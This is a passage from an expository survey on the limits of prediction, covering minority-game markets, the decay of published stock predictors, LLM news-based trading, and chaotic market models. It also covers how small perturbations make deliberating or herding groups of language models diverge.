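where ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average of A in rounds that follow history μ. H is zero if buyers and sellers balance on average after every history. Squaring prevents a surplus of buyers after one history from cancelling a surplus of sellers after another.

A game with three traders shows how competition reduces H. The traders remember only the last winning side, so there are two histories. Ann and Bob always choose the side that just won, and Cat always chooses the other. After a win for buyers, Ann and Bob buy and Cat sells, so A is +1 and sellers win. After a win for sellers, A is −1 and buyers win. The winning side therefore alternates, and H is (1² + (−1)²)/2 = 1.

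Now Dee and Eve join. Each uses either Ann's rule or Cat's, whichever has the higher score. A rule's score rises by the size of A when it picks the winning side and falls by the same amount when it doesn't. If the scores are tied, as they are at the start, both use Ann's rule.

| Round | Last winners | Dee and Eve | Buyers | Sellers | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buyers | buy | 4 | 1 | +3 |
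| 2 | sellers | buy | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 3 | sellers | buy | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | sellers | buy | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 5 | sellers | sell | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| 6 | buyers | sell | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 7 | buyers | sell | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 8 | buyers | sell | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Round 9 is the same as round 1. A adds up to 3 − 1 − 1 − 1 = 0 over the four rounds that follow a win for buyers, and to 1 + 1 + 1 − 3 = 0 over the four that follow a win for sellers. H has fallen from 1 to 0 because Dee and Eve's trading has removed the pattern.

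But the game now repeats every eight rounds, and an observer who remembers the last four winners can predict every round. H is zero only because it measures patterns that depend on the last winner alone.

### When competition removes the pattern

In large games, H depends mainly on the ratio α = P/N, the number of histories per agent. (This α is unrelated to the memory loss in the learning rules described earlier.) H is zero when α is below a critical value and positive when it is above. *Minority Games* (Yeung and Zhang, 2008) gives this value as about 0.337 for agents with two strategies each. With 101 agents who remember five rounds, α is 0.32, and both sides are about equally likely to win after any history. If the agents remember six rounds, α is 0.63, and buyers are more likely to win after some histories and sellers after others.

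Challet and Marsili, in *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, explain where the bias comes from and why it disappears. For about half of all histories, an agent has no choice because its two random strategies call for the same action. These fixed actions don't balance exactly, which creates a bias towards one side. Agents who do have a choice gain by joining the smaller side, which reduces the bias. They remove it completely when there are many agents and few histories. With few agents and many histories, some bias remains, and some agents keep one strategy permanently because it still does better even when they use it.

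Even then, the outcomes aren't random. Below the critical value, if buyers won the last time a history occurred, sellers tend to win the next time it occurs. Yeung and Zhang describe the result as a cycle of 2P rounds. In *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets*, Challet and Galla point out that H measures only the predictability of the next price change and doesn't detect such oscillations. The agents can't use the oscillation because their strategies prescribe the same action every time a history recurs, but a more sophisticated agent could. Challet and Marsili conclude that the game is free of exploitable patterns only at the critical value.

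Price swings are also large when H is zero. If everyone tossed a coin, the variance of A would equal N. Well below the critical value, many agents use the same or similar strategies and switch together, so the variance grows with N² instead. A forecaster would then know a large move is likely but could not predict its direction from the recent history.

Real trading is only partly a minority game. Challet and Galla consider a trader who buys, waits and then sells. Suppose the price is 100 when the trader decides to buy, but a surplus of buyers pushes it to 102 before the order goes through. The price later reaches 110 and the trader decides to sell, but a surplus of sellers pushes it down to 107 before the sale. The profit is 5 instead of 10. Being in the minority helps when buying and selling, but in between the trader gains if the majority keeps buying. The minority game therefore describes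 frequent trading better than long-term investment.

### Pockets of predictability

Some moments in these games are predictable further ahead than H suggests. In *A Mechanism for Pockets of Predictability in Complex Adaptive Systems*, Andersen and Sornette explain this with strategies they call decoupled, whose action two rounds from now doesn't depend on the next outcome. Suppose agents remember three rounds, with outcomes recorded as 0 or 1, and the history is now 000. After the next round it will be either 000 or 001. If a strategy prescribes buying after either history, anyone who knows the strategy can already tell that it will buy two rounds from now.

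If enough agents are using decoupled strategies that agree, the result two rounds ahead is determined before the next round's result is. For example, if 56 of 101 agents are already certain to buy and 4 to sell, the other 41 can't overturn the surplus of 52 buyers. Such a "prediction day" occurs when the decoupled agents' surplus exceeds N/2, where N is the total number of agents. The forecast assumes that no agent switches strategies in the meantime.

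If strategies and histories were combined at random, a prediction day would have a probability of less than one in a hundred trillion with 101 agents. In a simulated game where each agent had 12 strategies, 17.5% of rounds were prediction days, so the agents' choices had evidently become coordinated without communication. Prediction days were more common at low α, where H is zero. They can occur there because they depend on which strategies are in use at the moment, whereas H averages over every occurrence of a history. Forecasts several steps ahead are much harder to make this way, because strategies that ignore several outcomes in a row are very rare.

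An overseer with access to the agents' strategies could identify prediction days directly, but outsiders have to infer the strategies from prices. Andersen and Sornette fitted ten artificial markets to 61 days of the Nasdaq Composite, an index of US shares, and forecast whether it would rise or fall on each of the next 62 days. Their accuracy was 53% across all days, hardly better than a coin toss, but it rose to 67% on the 39 days with a stronger predicted surplus and 82% on the 17 days with a still stronger one.

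That is 14 correct forecasts out of 17, and coin flips would do at least as well less than 1% of the time. But the cut-off that selected those 17 days was the most favourable of several, apart from the two strictest, which gave perfect scores on only two days and one day. With another stricter cut-off, the method was right on only 7 days out of 10. The test also covers a single stretch of one index. It gives some reason to think real markets have predictable moments, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur.

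Periods when a market is predictable are temporary. In *Using Artificial Market Models to Forecast Financial Time-Series*, Gupta, Hauser and Johnson continuously estimate how many traders use each combination of strategies and how large the forecast's error is likely to be, so a forecaster can act only when the expected error is small. They found that as each predictable period ends, the estimates become inaccurate and the model has to learn the mix of strategies again. The method's forecast horizon therefore changes from day to day, and an average over all days would hide the few on which the forecast is useful.

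### What happens to published predictors

Financial economists have published many company characteristics that seemed to predict which shares would outperform others. The later performance of these predictors is the best real-world evidence of how fast patterns disappear. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies up to 2013. For each, they simulated buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest.

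Trading on a predictor of stock returns earned an average of 0.582% a month during the period the original study examined, 0.402% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.264% after publication. McLean and Pontiff estimate that, relative to the same predictor's returns in the original period, returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it.

The three main explanations for such predictors imply different patterns of returns. If the original finding was luck, the return should vanish as soon as the original data end. If the return was a fair reward for risk, publication should not change it. If it came from a pricing mistake, traders who read the study should exploit the mistake and shrink it. Returns actually fell both after the original data ended and again after publication, but not to zero. McLean and Pontiff treat the first fall, of 26%, as the most that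 statistical bias can explain, since some traders probably learned of a predictor before its publication. That leaves at least 32 percentage points of the total decline to be explained by trading prompted by the research.

Other evidence also points to trading. After publication, investors traded the shares concerned more and bet more against those the predictor ranked low. Returns stayed higher where trading against the mistake was costly or risky. A newly published predictor's returns began to move more closely with those of other published predictors, as would happen if the same investors were using them all.

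The cause of the decline is still hard to isolate. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) warns that the same decline can come from chance or from changes in risk premiums, volatility, trading costs or the sample of companies. But pure luck in the original studies is a poor explanation for most of the decline. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) cites research on 153 predictors in 93 countries, which found that most of the predictors also held up in new data. The strongest predictors weakened after publication in a way that fits investors learning their true value.

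The newest estimates are lower. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 predictors. It compares the years up to 2005 with those since, and all shares with the larger ones that make up 90% of the market's value.

| Median return per month, before costs | Up to 2005 | From 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| All shares | 0.48% | 0.19% |
| Larger shares only | 0.26% | 0.07% |

Even small trading costs would cancel out the last figure, which may also be mostly noise. If none of the predictors worked, chance would give their t-statistics (each average return divided by its standard error) a variance of about 1. The variance for larger shares since 2006 was 1.09, so only about 8% of it reflects real differences between predictors.

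Chen and Welch believe that the original patterns were real and that investors' trading has since eliminated them. But they divide the data by calendar date, not by publication date, so the decline they measure includes the effect of cheaper and faster electronic trading as well as that of academic research.

Neither study measured a forecast horizon, and McLean and Pontiff say they know of no theory of how long the decay should take, but their averages allow a rough estimate. Suppose an investor forecasts that a predictor will keep earning its original return, and counts the forecast as good enough if at least half of that return materialises. The average predictor kept 69% of its return between the end of the original data and publication, and 45% after publication, so the forecast was good enough only until publication. Publication came an average of 56 months after the original data ended,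 which gives a horizon of between four and five years. This horizon applies to an average return over many months and many shares, not to the price of one share.

### AI models that read the news

Language models can now read company news far faster than human analysts, and *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this lets them predict share prices. At 9:15 each morning, before the US market opened, AI models read the news about S&P 500 companies and forecast how each share would perform. The main model had been trained further on news and prices from 2024 and 2025. The researchers fixed their analysis plan in advance and looked at the price data for January to July 2026 only once.

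The researchers measured success by the information coefficient, the correlation between forecasts and actual price moves, which is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for useless ones. The main model scored 0.065 in the last quarter of 2025, when they were still choosing their methods, but only 0.020 in 2026, which was too low to rule out chance. Every model with a clearly positive score in 2025 did worse in 2026, so overfitting by the main model can't be the whole explanation. None of the trading strategies chosen in advance passed the study's test of profitability after costs.

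Forecasts from three commercial models had correlations of 0.074 to 0.077 with the price change between the previous evening's close and the morning's open, but about zero with the change during the trading day that followed. The forecasts were based on a correct reading of the news, but the price already reflected it by the time anyone could trade at the open. For a trader, the useful forecast horizon therefore ended before the market opened.

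When the models looked again later in the day, they couldn't tell whether the market had reacted too much or too little.

The commercial models were released after the test period, so memory of that period might have given them an unfair advantage. The researchers removed company names, but the models could still pick the right company out of four in 62% to 74% of cases, against 28% for a simple baseline. Memory of the test period should make forecasts look better than they are, so it can't explain why these models failed to predict prices after the open.

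Dehkordi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Lopez-Lira and Tang, which found that ChatGPT's reading of overnight headlines did predict a small further price move during the day, although costs of 0.2% per purchase and sale made trading on it unprofitable. The two studies used different models and news, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that the opportunity has since disappeared. Neither study shows who moves prices before the market opens. AI traders may have shortened how far ahead prices can be predicted, but human traders have long reacted to company news within minutes.

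### Chaos without news or learning

Prices can also become unpredictable when no news arrives and nobody learns. Hicks (2026), in *Market Makers and Risk Aversion*, models a market with two quantities, the price x and the inventory v held by market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy from and sell to other traders. The price tends to return to its equilibrium x₀, and market makers try to bring their inventory back to zero. In the simulations, the equations amount to

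x″ = −Kₓ(x − x₀) − εv²x,

v″ = −Kᵥv − εx²v,

where x″ and v″ are the accelerations of price and inventory, and Kₓ and Kᵥ set the strength of the two pulls. The parameter ε is the market makers' aversion to risk. If ε is zero, the price and the inventory swing back and forth independently, like two pendulums. If ε is large, each disturbs the other and the motion becomes chaotic. Market makers who dislike risk can't hold enough stock to guide the price back smoothly.

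Hicks tested how well past prices predict the next one. The method takes the latest two, three or four prices, finds the eight most similar stretches in the past, and averages the prices that followed them. With ε at 0.1 and prices recorded every 10 Lyapunov times, the forecast's typical error was 0.97 standard deviations, compared with 1 for always predicting the long-run average price. With about 23 Lyapunov times between prices, the method did no better on the real sequence than on a randomly shuffled copy. When ε was only 0.0001, prices remained predictable even at this interval.

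This comes closer to measuring a forecast horizon than any of the other market studies. For a user who needs an error at least 5% below the baseline's, the horizon is less than 10 Lyapunov times. That limit applies only to this forecasting method, and a forecaster who knew the equations could predict further ahead. But to predict 23 Lyapunov times ahead, that forecaster would have to know the starting state to better than one part in ten billion, because a small error grows about ten billionfold over that time. Hicks doesn't fit the model to a real market, so the horizon can't be converted into hours or days.

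The size of price movements stayed predictable for longer than the price itself. At an interval of about 32 Lyapunov times, a statistical test still detected a tendency for large moves to follow large moves in 30% of simulated runs, compared with 3% for shuffled prices. By then, forecasting the price from its history had stopped working in nearly every run. A risk manager, who needs to know how far the price might move, could therefore predict further ahead than a trader who needs to know the direction.

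### One starting point, two endings

Averages aren't always easier to predict than paths. Steinbacher, Steinbacher and Steinbacher (2025), in *Bimodal Dynamics of the Artificial Limit Order Book Stock Exchange*, simulated a market with 10,000 traders who all started with equal amounts of money and shares. In each period, every trader randomly guessed a price change between −15% and +15% and placed an order to buy or sell one share accordingly. The simulation matched the best offers and recorded the last price. They ran it 50 times from the same starting point, for 5,000 periods each time.

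In 28 of the 50 runs, the price fell from 10 to zero and stayed there. In the other 22, it settled into small fluctuations, with final prices between 5.37 and 6.62. Which ending a run reached depended on the random guesses along the way. The average final price across all 50 runs was about 2.6, but no run ended at that price. A useful forecast at the start would give the probability of each ending. The estimated probability of the price falling to zero was 56%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

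The average prices of the two groups of runs became statistically distinguishable after 650 to 700 periods, but an observer of a single run might have to wait longer to know how it would end. Steinbacher and colleagues estimate that a price of about 3.5 to 3.7 separates the two outcomes. Even once a collapse was likely, its date remained uncertain, with the price reaching zero anywhere between periods 2,117 and 4,607.

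A Lyapunov exponent would have been a poor guide to this market's behavior. The estimates were positive on average but tiny, and they depended heavily on the time delay chosen to reconstruct the market's state from its prices. Changing the delay from 50 periods to 4,500 lowered the average exponent by a factor of more than 200. The exponent also doesn't show whether the price will end up at zero, which is what an overseer of this market would mainly want to know.

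## How small differences grow when language models deliberate

When several language models discuss a question and decide it together, they can reach different decisions from almost the same start, just as the simulated stock market could end in either of two ways. Each model reads what the others have written, so a difference in one message can change the replies, and then the replies to those. Developers sometimes set up these discussions hoping that the group will even out its members' errors. That would also make its decisions easier to predict, but the growth of small differences can prevent it.

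### The same case in different words

Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, tested committees of five models on 12 policy cases, two each on immigration, health, income, climate, speech and AI governance. Each case offered three options. In each of 20 rounds, every model read the case, a table of the committee's current positions and a selection of earlier arguments. It then wrote an argument and scored how strongly it preferred each option. After the last round, the committee made a decision.

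In the main test, all five committee members were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). This removed randomness, so running the same committee twice on the same text produced identical transcripts. An overseer with the model and the exact text could therefore predict the whole discussion by running it in advance.

The researchers then tested 20 versions of each case: the original, ten rephrasings and nine that differed only in formatting. They checked by hand that the numbers, options and constraints stayed the same. The discussions still diverged in nearly all the cases, and the committee often reached a different decision. Shimao and colleagues define the committee's fragility as the share of versions that don't lead to its most common decision. At a fragility of 0.60, only 8 of the 20 versions lead to that decision.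 An overseer who knows the facts of such a case, but not how someone will word it, can't reliably forecast the decision.

Single models are also sensitive to wording, but on average discussion seems to add to that sensitivity. When the same models judged each case once without discussion, rewording often changed fewer decisions, especially in cases where the full committee was very fragile. This wasn't true in every setting.

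### How fast committees separate

To measure the separation, Shimao and colleagues average the five members' preferences in each round. If p̄ᵢ(t) is that average for run i in round t, and there are R runs, the average distance between two runs is

D(t) = [2 / (R(R − 1))] Σ_{i<j} ‖p̄ᵢ(t) − p̄ⱼ(t)‖.

For example, if one committee's preferences are 60%, 30% and 10% and another's are 50%, 30% and 20%, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14. The largest possible distance is √2, or about 1.41, which occurs when each committee is certain of a different option.

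The growth rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the distance D(t) over rounds 3 to 20, much as one would estimate a Lyapunov exponent. Dividing ln 2 by this rate gives the time in which the distance doubles. Shimao and colleagues give rates for one health case that they ran about 20 times on commercial models, with the same text each time. They used the models through an API, a service that lets programs send text to a provider's model. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero.

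| Committee | Growth rate per round | Doubling time | Growth from round 3 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 31 rounds | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 13 rounds | 2.5 times |
| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 7 rounds | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 13 rounds | 2.4 times |

The roles were a chair and advocates for welfare, rights, equity and security. The mixed committee combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Assigning roles sped up the separation when all members were the same model but slowed it in the mixed committee, so adding diversity doesn't always make a committee less predictable. The chair, who had to combine the others' views, mattered most in this case. Removing the chair also reduced the estimated growth rate in the four other cases tested, though the evidence was strong in only one.

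Shortening the models' memory also slowed the separation. The models normally saw up to 15 earlier arguments. Showing them only three lowered the growth rate in all four cases tested, and showing them only one lowered it in both cases tested. This suggests that differences grow partly because the models keep reacting to old arguments. The experiment didn't test whether committees with shorter memories made worse decisions.

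The doubling times make the growth look more clearly exponential than it is. The longest is 31 rounds, but the discussion lasted only 20. If D(t) grew in proportion to the round number, the same fitting method would give a rate of 0.102, which is higher than any in the table. If D(t) grew with the square root of the round number, as it does when independent random changes add up, the method would give 0.051. The fitted rates alone therefore don't show that small differences were being amplified.

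API runs pick up new random changes because a provider's computers can produce slightly different results for the same request, and each of the 100 messages in a discussion can add another difference. Shimao and colleagues therefore treat the API results as evidence that real committees are unreliable, and rely on the runs without randomness to show that small differences grow. They describe the growth rate as an index of instability rather than proof of chaos.

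Exponential growth couldn't continue for long anyway, because the distance can't exceed 1.41. At the fastest rate in the table, a distance of 0.14 would reach that maximum in about 24 more rounds.

### From a rounding error to a different word

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and at temperature zero it chooses the token with the highest score. The gap between the top two candidates is

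m = ℓ₁ − ℓ₂,

where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are their scores. The model considers the first token e^m times as probable as the second. With a gap of 0.1, the first token is only 1.1 times as probable, and with a gap of 5 it is about 148 times as probable. The model chooses the first token in both cases, but a disturbance that lowers the gap by 0.2 changes the choice only where the gap was 0.1.

Ordinary computer arithmetic can cause small disturbances. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gets 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Large computing systems don't always add numbers in the same order. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) made changes of about this size to the numbers that represent a prompt inside a model. Most had no effect, but a few caused sudden jumps in the model's internal state. When the top two candidates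 were almost tied, moving the input by one ten-billionth changed which one ranked first about 16% of the time.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tracked how small differences grow in a single small model by running it many times from slightly different versions of the same prompt. In about 90% of the pairs they compared, the two texts were identical at first, although the model's internal states differed. Then one token differed, and the texts quickly diverged until the distance between them levelled off. An exponential curve usually fitted this sudden divergence poorly, so the researchers instead counted the tokens before the texts first differed. A word-for-word forecast stays perfect for that many tokens and becomes useless soon after.

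*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) compared repeated runs of a coding agent. Half of the pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at the normal temperature, and by the 56th at temperature zero. In one example, an early difference led to a different first action. One run then changed the wrong part of the program and failed, while the other found the error and succeeded.

Jaca and colleagues also limited how much earlier text their model could use. With a medium window, the altered prompt left the window before it had changed any token, so the texts never separated, but with a long window they separated again. Shorter memory may have made the committees more stable for a similar reason, although their members could always reread the case.

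### From a different word to a different decision

In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B discuss how a country should finance universal health care, again for 20 rounds and with no randomness. They picked tokens near the start of five messages, some with a small gap between the model's top two candidates and some with a large one. They replayed the discussion up to the chosen token, shifted the model's internal state in some direction, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed. They call such a change a branch.

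The discussion branched in 604 of 5,120 trials at tokens with a small gap, and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a large gap. The published counts also let readers separate the results by the size of the push relative to the size of the internal state.

| Size of push | Branches at small gaps | Branches at large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 142 of 3,840 | 0 of 1,920 |
| 0.3 | 128 of 640 | 0 of 320 |
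| 1.0 | 334 of 640 | 0 of 320 |

More than half of the branches came from the strongest push, which was as large as the internal state and far larger than a rounding error. The first row includes control trials with no push, none of which branched. These pushes show which tokens are vulnerable, but not how often a real committee would branch.

The direction of the push also mattered. A push calculated to narrow the gap caused a branch in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for an equally strong push that widened it. This supports the explanation that a token is easier to change when it is nearly tied with another.

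To see whether a changed word affects the outcome, the researchers continued 15 of the branched discussions to the end. The text stayed different in all 15. In four, the committee's preferences or decision also changed, and three of these ended with a different decision. In the other 11, the decision stayed the same and any effect on the committee's preferences had disappeared by the end.

Those 15 discussions were selected cases, so three out of 15 isn't an estimate of how often a changed word alters a decision. The main results also come from only ten tokens with small gaps and five with large ones, each tested many times. The contrast reappeared in five other policy cases, where 15% of trials at small gaps branched compared with 0.2% at large gaps, and in an even smaller Qwen model. An overseer with access to a model's scores could use the gaps to find points where a discussion might easily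 have gone differently, though changing many of these tokens wouldn't affect the decision.

### Does interaction make the difference larger?

The branch study didn't test a single model working alone, so it can't show whether a committee amplifies a changed word more than one model would. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of comparison using the prisoner's dilemma. In each of ten rounds, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

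The researchers described the same personality to a model in either plain or more descriptive wording. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98% of the time with the plain wording and 23% with the descriptive wording, a difference of 75 percentage points. Against four opponents that followed fixed rules, the change in wording shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of only 27 points.

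Interaction also increased the effect by 46 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 29 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but reduced it by 9 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. Whether interaction makes behaviour harder to predict therefore depends on the model.

Part of the increase may come from the design of the test. The two copies were matched, so both apparently received the new description, which would have introduced the change twice. Three of the four fixed opponents also did not respond to the model's moves: one always cooperated, one always defected and one chose at random. Only the fourth, which copied the model's previous move, could react to a change in the model's behaviour.

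Communication can also make behaviour steadier. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the course of individual repeated games became more persistent when models could exchange free, non-binding messages during play.

### Conversations that settle down

Long conversations between models often become repetitive, which should make them easier to predict. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a task. They did this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They represented the meaning of every ten rounds of text as a vector and measured its distance from the vector for the first ten rounds. A distance of 0 means that the two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means that the texts are unrelated.

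On average, the second half of the conversations was only 0.19 from the start. The models kept introducing new words, but the range of meaning narrowed, which Kong and colleagues call semantic collapse. They tried 13 kinds of remedy, including higher temperatures, different prompts, more models and mixed models, and none reliably restored a wider range of coherent ideas. A single model that kept reading its own output settled similarly, so the effect may not require a group.

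The early rounds also helped to predict the late ones. The researchers assumed that the distance from the first round approaches a fixed level d at a rate γ:

D̂(t) = d[1 − e^(−γ(t − 1))].

Kong and colleagues fitted this curve to the first 50 rounds and used it to forecast the average distance over rounds 951 to 1,000. The average error was 0.06, and the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.69, so the forecasts captured roughly half the variation between conversations. They were made about 900 rounds ahead, far beyond the point at which anyone could predict the words. But Kong and colleagues didn't compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the distance at round 50 would stay the same. The curve also predicts only how far a conversation will move from its start, not what it will be about.

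Which models are talking partly predicts where their conversation will go. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Two copies of the same model usually ended in a region of style and meaning typical of that model, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. When two different models debated, each drew the other towards its own region, but not equally. Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily drawn away from its own region.

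Instructions also affect whether a model's output settles. In *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025), a model's output settled when it repeatedly paraphrased its own text but kept moving away when it repeatedly negated the text. The experiment covered one small model and 50 steps.

### How runs can separate while each one settles

Kong and colleagues found both semantic collapse within conversations and, as in the committee results, divergence between them. At temperature zero, where models generate text without randomness, conversations between copies of Phi-4 stayed within an average of 0.15 of their own starting points but were 0.45 apart from one another. For GPT-4-mini, the figures were 0.11 and 0.27. Each run gave the models different names and identification numbers. Kong and colleagues suggest that this was enough to send the conversations in different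 directions, which the models then maintained.

A simple example shows how differences can grow even though every run settles. Let x be a committee's leaning, from −1 if it firmly supports option B to +1 if it firmly supports option A. Suppose that each round of discussion strengthens whatever leaning the committee already has:

x′ = 1.5x − 0.5x³,

where x′ is the leaning in the next round. The table follows three committees.

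| Round | First committee | Second committee | Third committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.48 | −0.48 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two committees start almost in agreement, and the distance between them at first grows by half each round. They then settle into steady positions on opposite sides. This example is not chaotic, although measuring only the early rounds would give a positive growth rate. The first and third committees also move apart for a while, but they reach the same decision.

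A forecaster who can measure a leaning only to within 0.05 can't tell at the start what the first two committees will decide. By round 4, a measurement with the same precision is enough to forecast both decisions, however many rounds remain. If real committees behave like this, an overseer who watches the first few rounds could predict much more than one who has to approve the committee in advance.

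Some evidence suggests that conversations become easier to predict from their own past. Kong and colleagues measured how much a computer could compress each part of a transcript when it already had the earlier parts, since predictable text compresses more. Late parts compressed better than early ones. A conversation's own history also helped more than the history of another conversation between copies of the same model, and this advantage grew slightly over time, as one would expect if each run settles into its own pattern.

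Discussions that use similar language can still lead to different decisions. Two committees might both spend 20 rounds discussing costs, access and waiting times, and then one might choose a public insurer and the other regulated private insurers. A measure of meaning could rate their transcripts as similar even though their preferences were far apart. Participants in the conversations that Kong and colleagues studied did not have to make a decision, and Shimao and colleagues focused on the distance between discussions rather than on whether each one settled. It is therefore uncertain how early in a discussion an observer could predict a real committee's decision.

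## How copying makes large groups of language models unpredictable

Members of a committee read one another's arguments, but agents in larger groups often see only what others chose, such as which product has the most recommendations or which code passed a test. Even this can make the outcome hard to predict. If agents tend to copy popular choices, an option with an early lead attracts more of them and its lead grows. This effect, called cumulative advantage, makes the winner depend partly on which agents happened to choose first.

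### A simple urn

The standard mathematical example is Pólya's urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn along with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Each draw represents an agent who copies a randomly chosen predecessor.

The chance that the first two draws are both red is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are blue is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. More generally, after n draws, every number of red draws from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). An urn with 100 balls is therefore as likely to contain one red ball as 50 or 99. If a coin toss decided each new ball's colour instead, nearly every urn of that size would be about half red.

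The share of red balls settles because each new ball changes it less than the one before, but it settles at a different value in each run. How well anyone can predict that value depends on when they make the forecast.

| Balls in the urn | Red balls | Forecast of the long-run red share | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 29 points |
| 12 | 9 | 75% | 12 points |
| 100 | 75 | 75% | 4 points |

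A forecaster can predict almost nothing about the long-run share before the first draw, but watching ten draws cuts the forecast error by more than half.

### Forty-eight songs in parallel worlds

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect by repeating a well-known human experiment with language models. The original experiment, Music Lab, was published in 2006 by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts. Participants listened to 48 unfamiliar songs and could download the ones they liked. The researchers ran two experiments, each with nine separate "worlds". In eight worlds, participants saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, the independent world, they saw no counts.

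The eight worlds all started from zero and developed separately, so the differences between them show how much a song's success depended on chance. Showing the counts made success more unequal within each world and less predictable from one world to the next. Both effects were stronger when the songs appeared in order of popularity.

Hashemi and colleagues tested 13 models on 48 newly generated songs, with 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Every agent received a short description of a person, including age, country and favourite kinds of music. It chose four songs by title, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Each model's agents were split into one independent world of 1,440 and 16 worlds of 720 in which agents saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of those 16 worlds listed the titles in random order, and the other eight listed the most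 recommended songs first.

The study uses Music Lab's measure of unpredictability, U. Let pⱼ(i) be song i's share of all recommendations in world j. For each song, the researchers average the difference in share over the 28 possible pairs of the eight worlds, and then average the result over all 48 songs:

uᵢ = (1/28) Σ_{j<k} |pⱼ(i) − pₖ(i)|,

U = (1/48) Σᵢ uᵢ.

The values look small because most songs have small shares. Multiplying U by 24 makes them easier to interpret. The result is the average fraction of recommendations that would have to move to other songs to make one world match another. (The differences add up to 48U, and moving a recommendation changes the shares of two songs.)

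When agents saw no counts, U averaged 0.0028, so two groups of 720 agents differed in about 7% of their recommendations. With counts and sorted titles, U averaged 0.024, so the groups differed in 57% of their recommendations. Showing counts without sorting also raised U in all 13 models, and sorting raised it further in 12 of them. Lowering the temperature didn't reduce the differences between worlds.

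An overseer could still have forecast that a few songs would dominate, but not which ones. In all 13 models, recommendations became more concentrated when agents saw counts and sorted titles. On average, they were as unequal as if ten of the 48 songs had shared all the recommendations equally. Without counts, the equivalent number was about 27 songs.

### What the first 30 agents decide

Hashemi and colleagues also compared two predictors of a song's popularity. The first was its share in the independent world, which measures how much it appeals to agents who can't see what others chose. The second was its share among the first 30 agents in the world where popularity was being predicted. The table gives each predictor's correlation with popularity when the titles were sorted.

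| | Song's own appeal | Choices of the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People in Music Lab | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The first 30 agents predicted a title's popularity better than its appeal did for all 13 models when titles were sorted, and for 12 when they weren't. People differed in the unsorted case, where a song's appeal predicted its popularity much better than the first 30 participants did (0.74 against 0.32).

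For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, testing agents alone would have been almost useless for predicting what a connected group would recommend. An overseer who watched the first 4% of agents in the group could have predicted the rest almost perfectly. For GPT-5, testing agents alone would have worked nearly as well as watching the first agents in the group.

### Whether groups correct an early mistake

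A song that owes its lead to luck might lose it as more agents judge the song for themselves. Hashemi and colleagues split the recommendations in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the independent world. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later choices were closer to the songs' own appeal. With sorted titles, the average rank correlation with the independent world rose from 0.58 to 0.66. Some of the model worlds moved towards the songs' own appeal and others moved away, and with sorted titles the average change was close to zero.

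This doesn't prove that the models would never correct themselves, because correction can be extremely slow. Suppose each agent copies a random earlier choice with probability c and otherwise follows its own taste, which favours red with probability p. If the share of red after n choices is x, the next choice is red with probability (1 − c)p + cx. The expected change in the share is then

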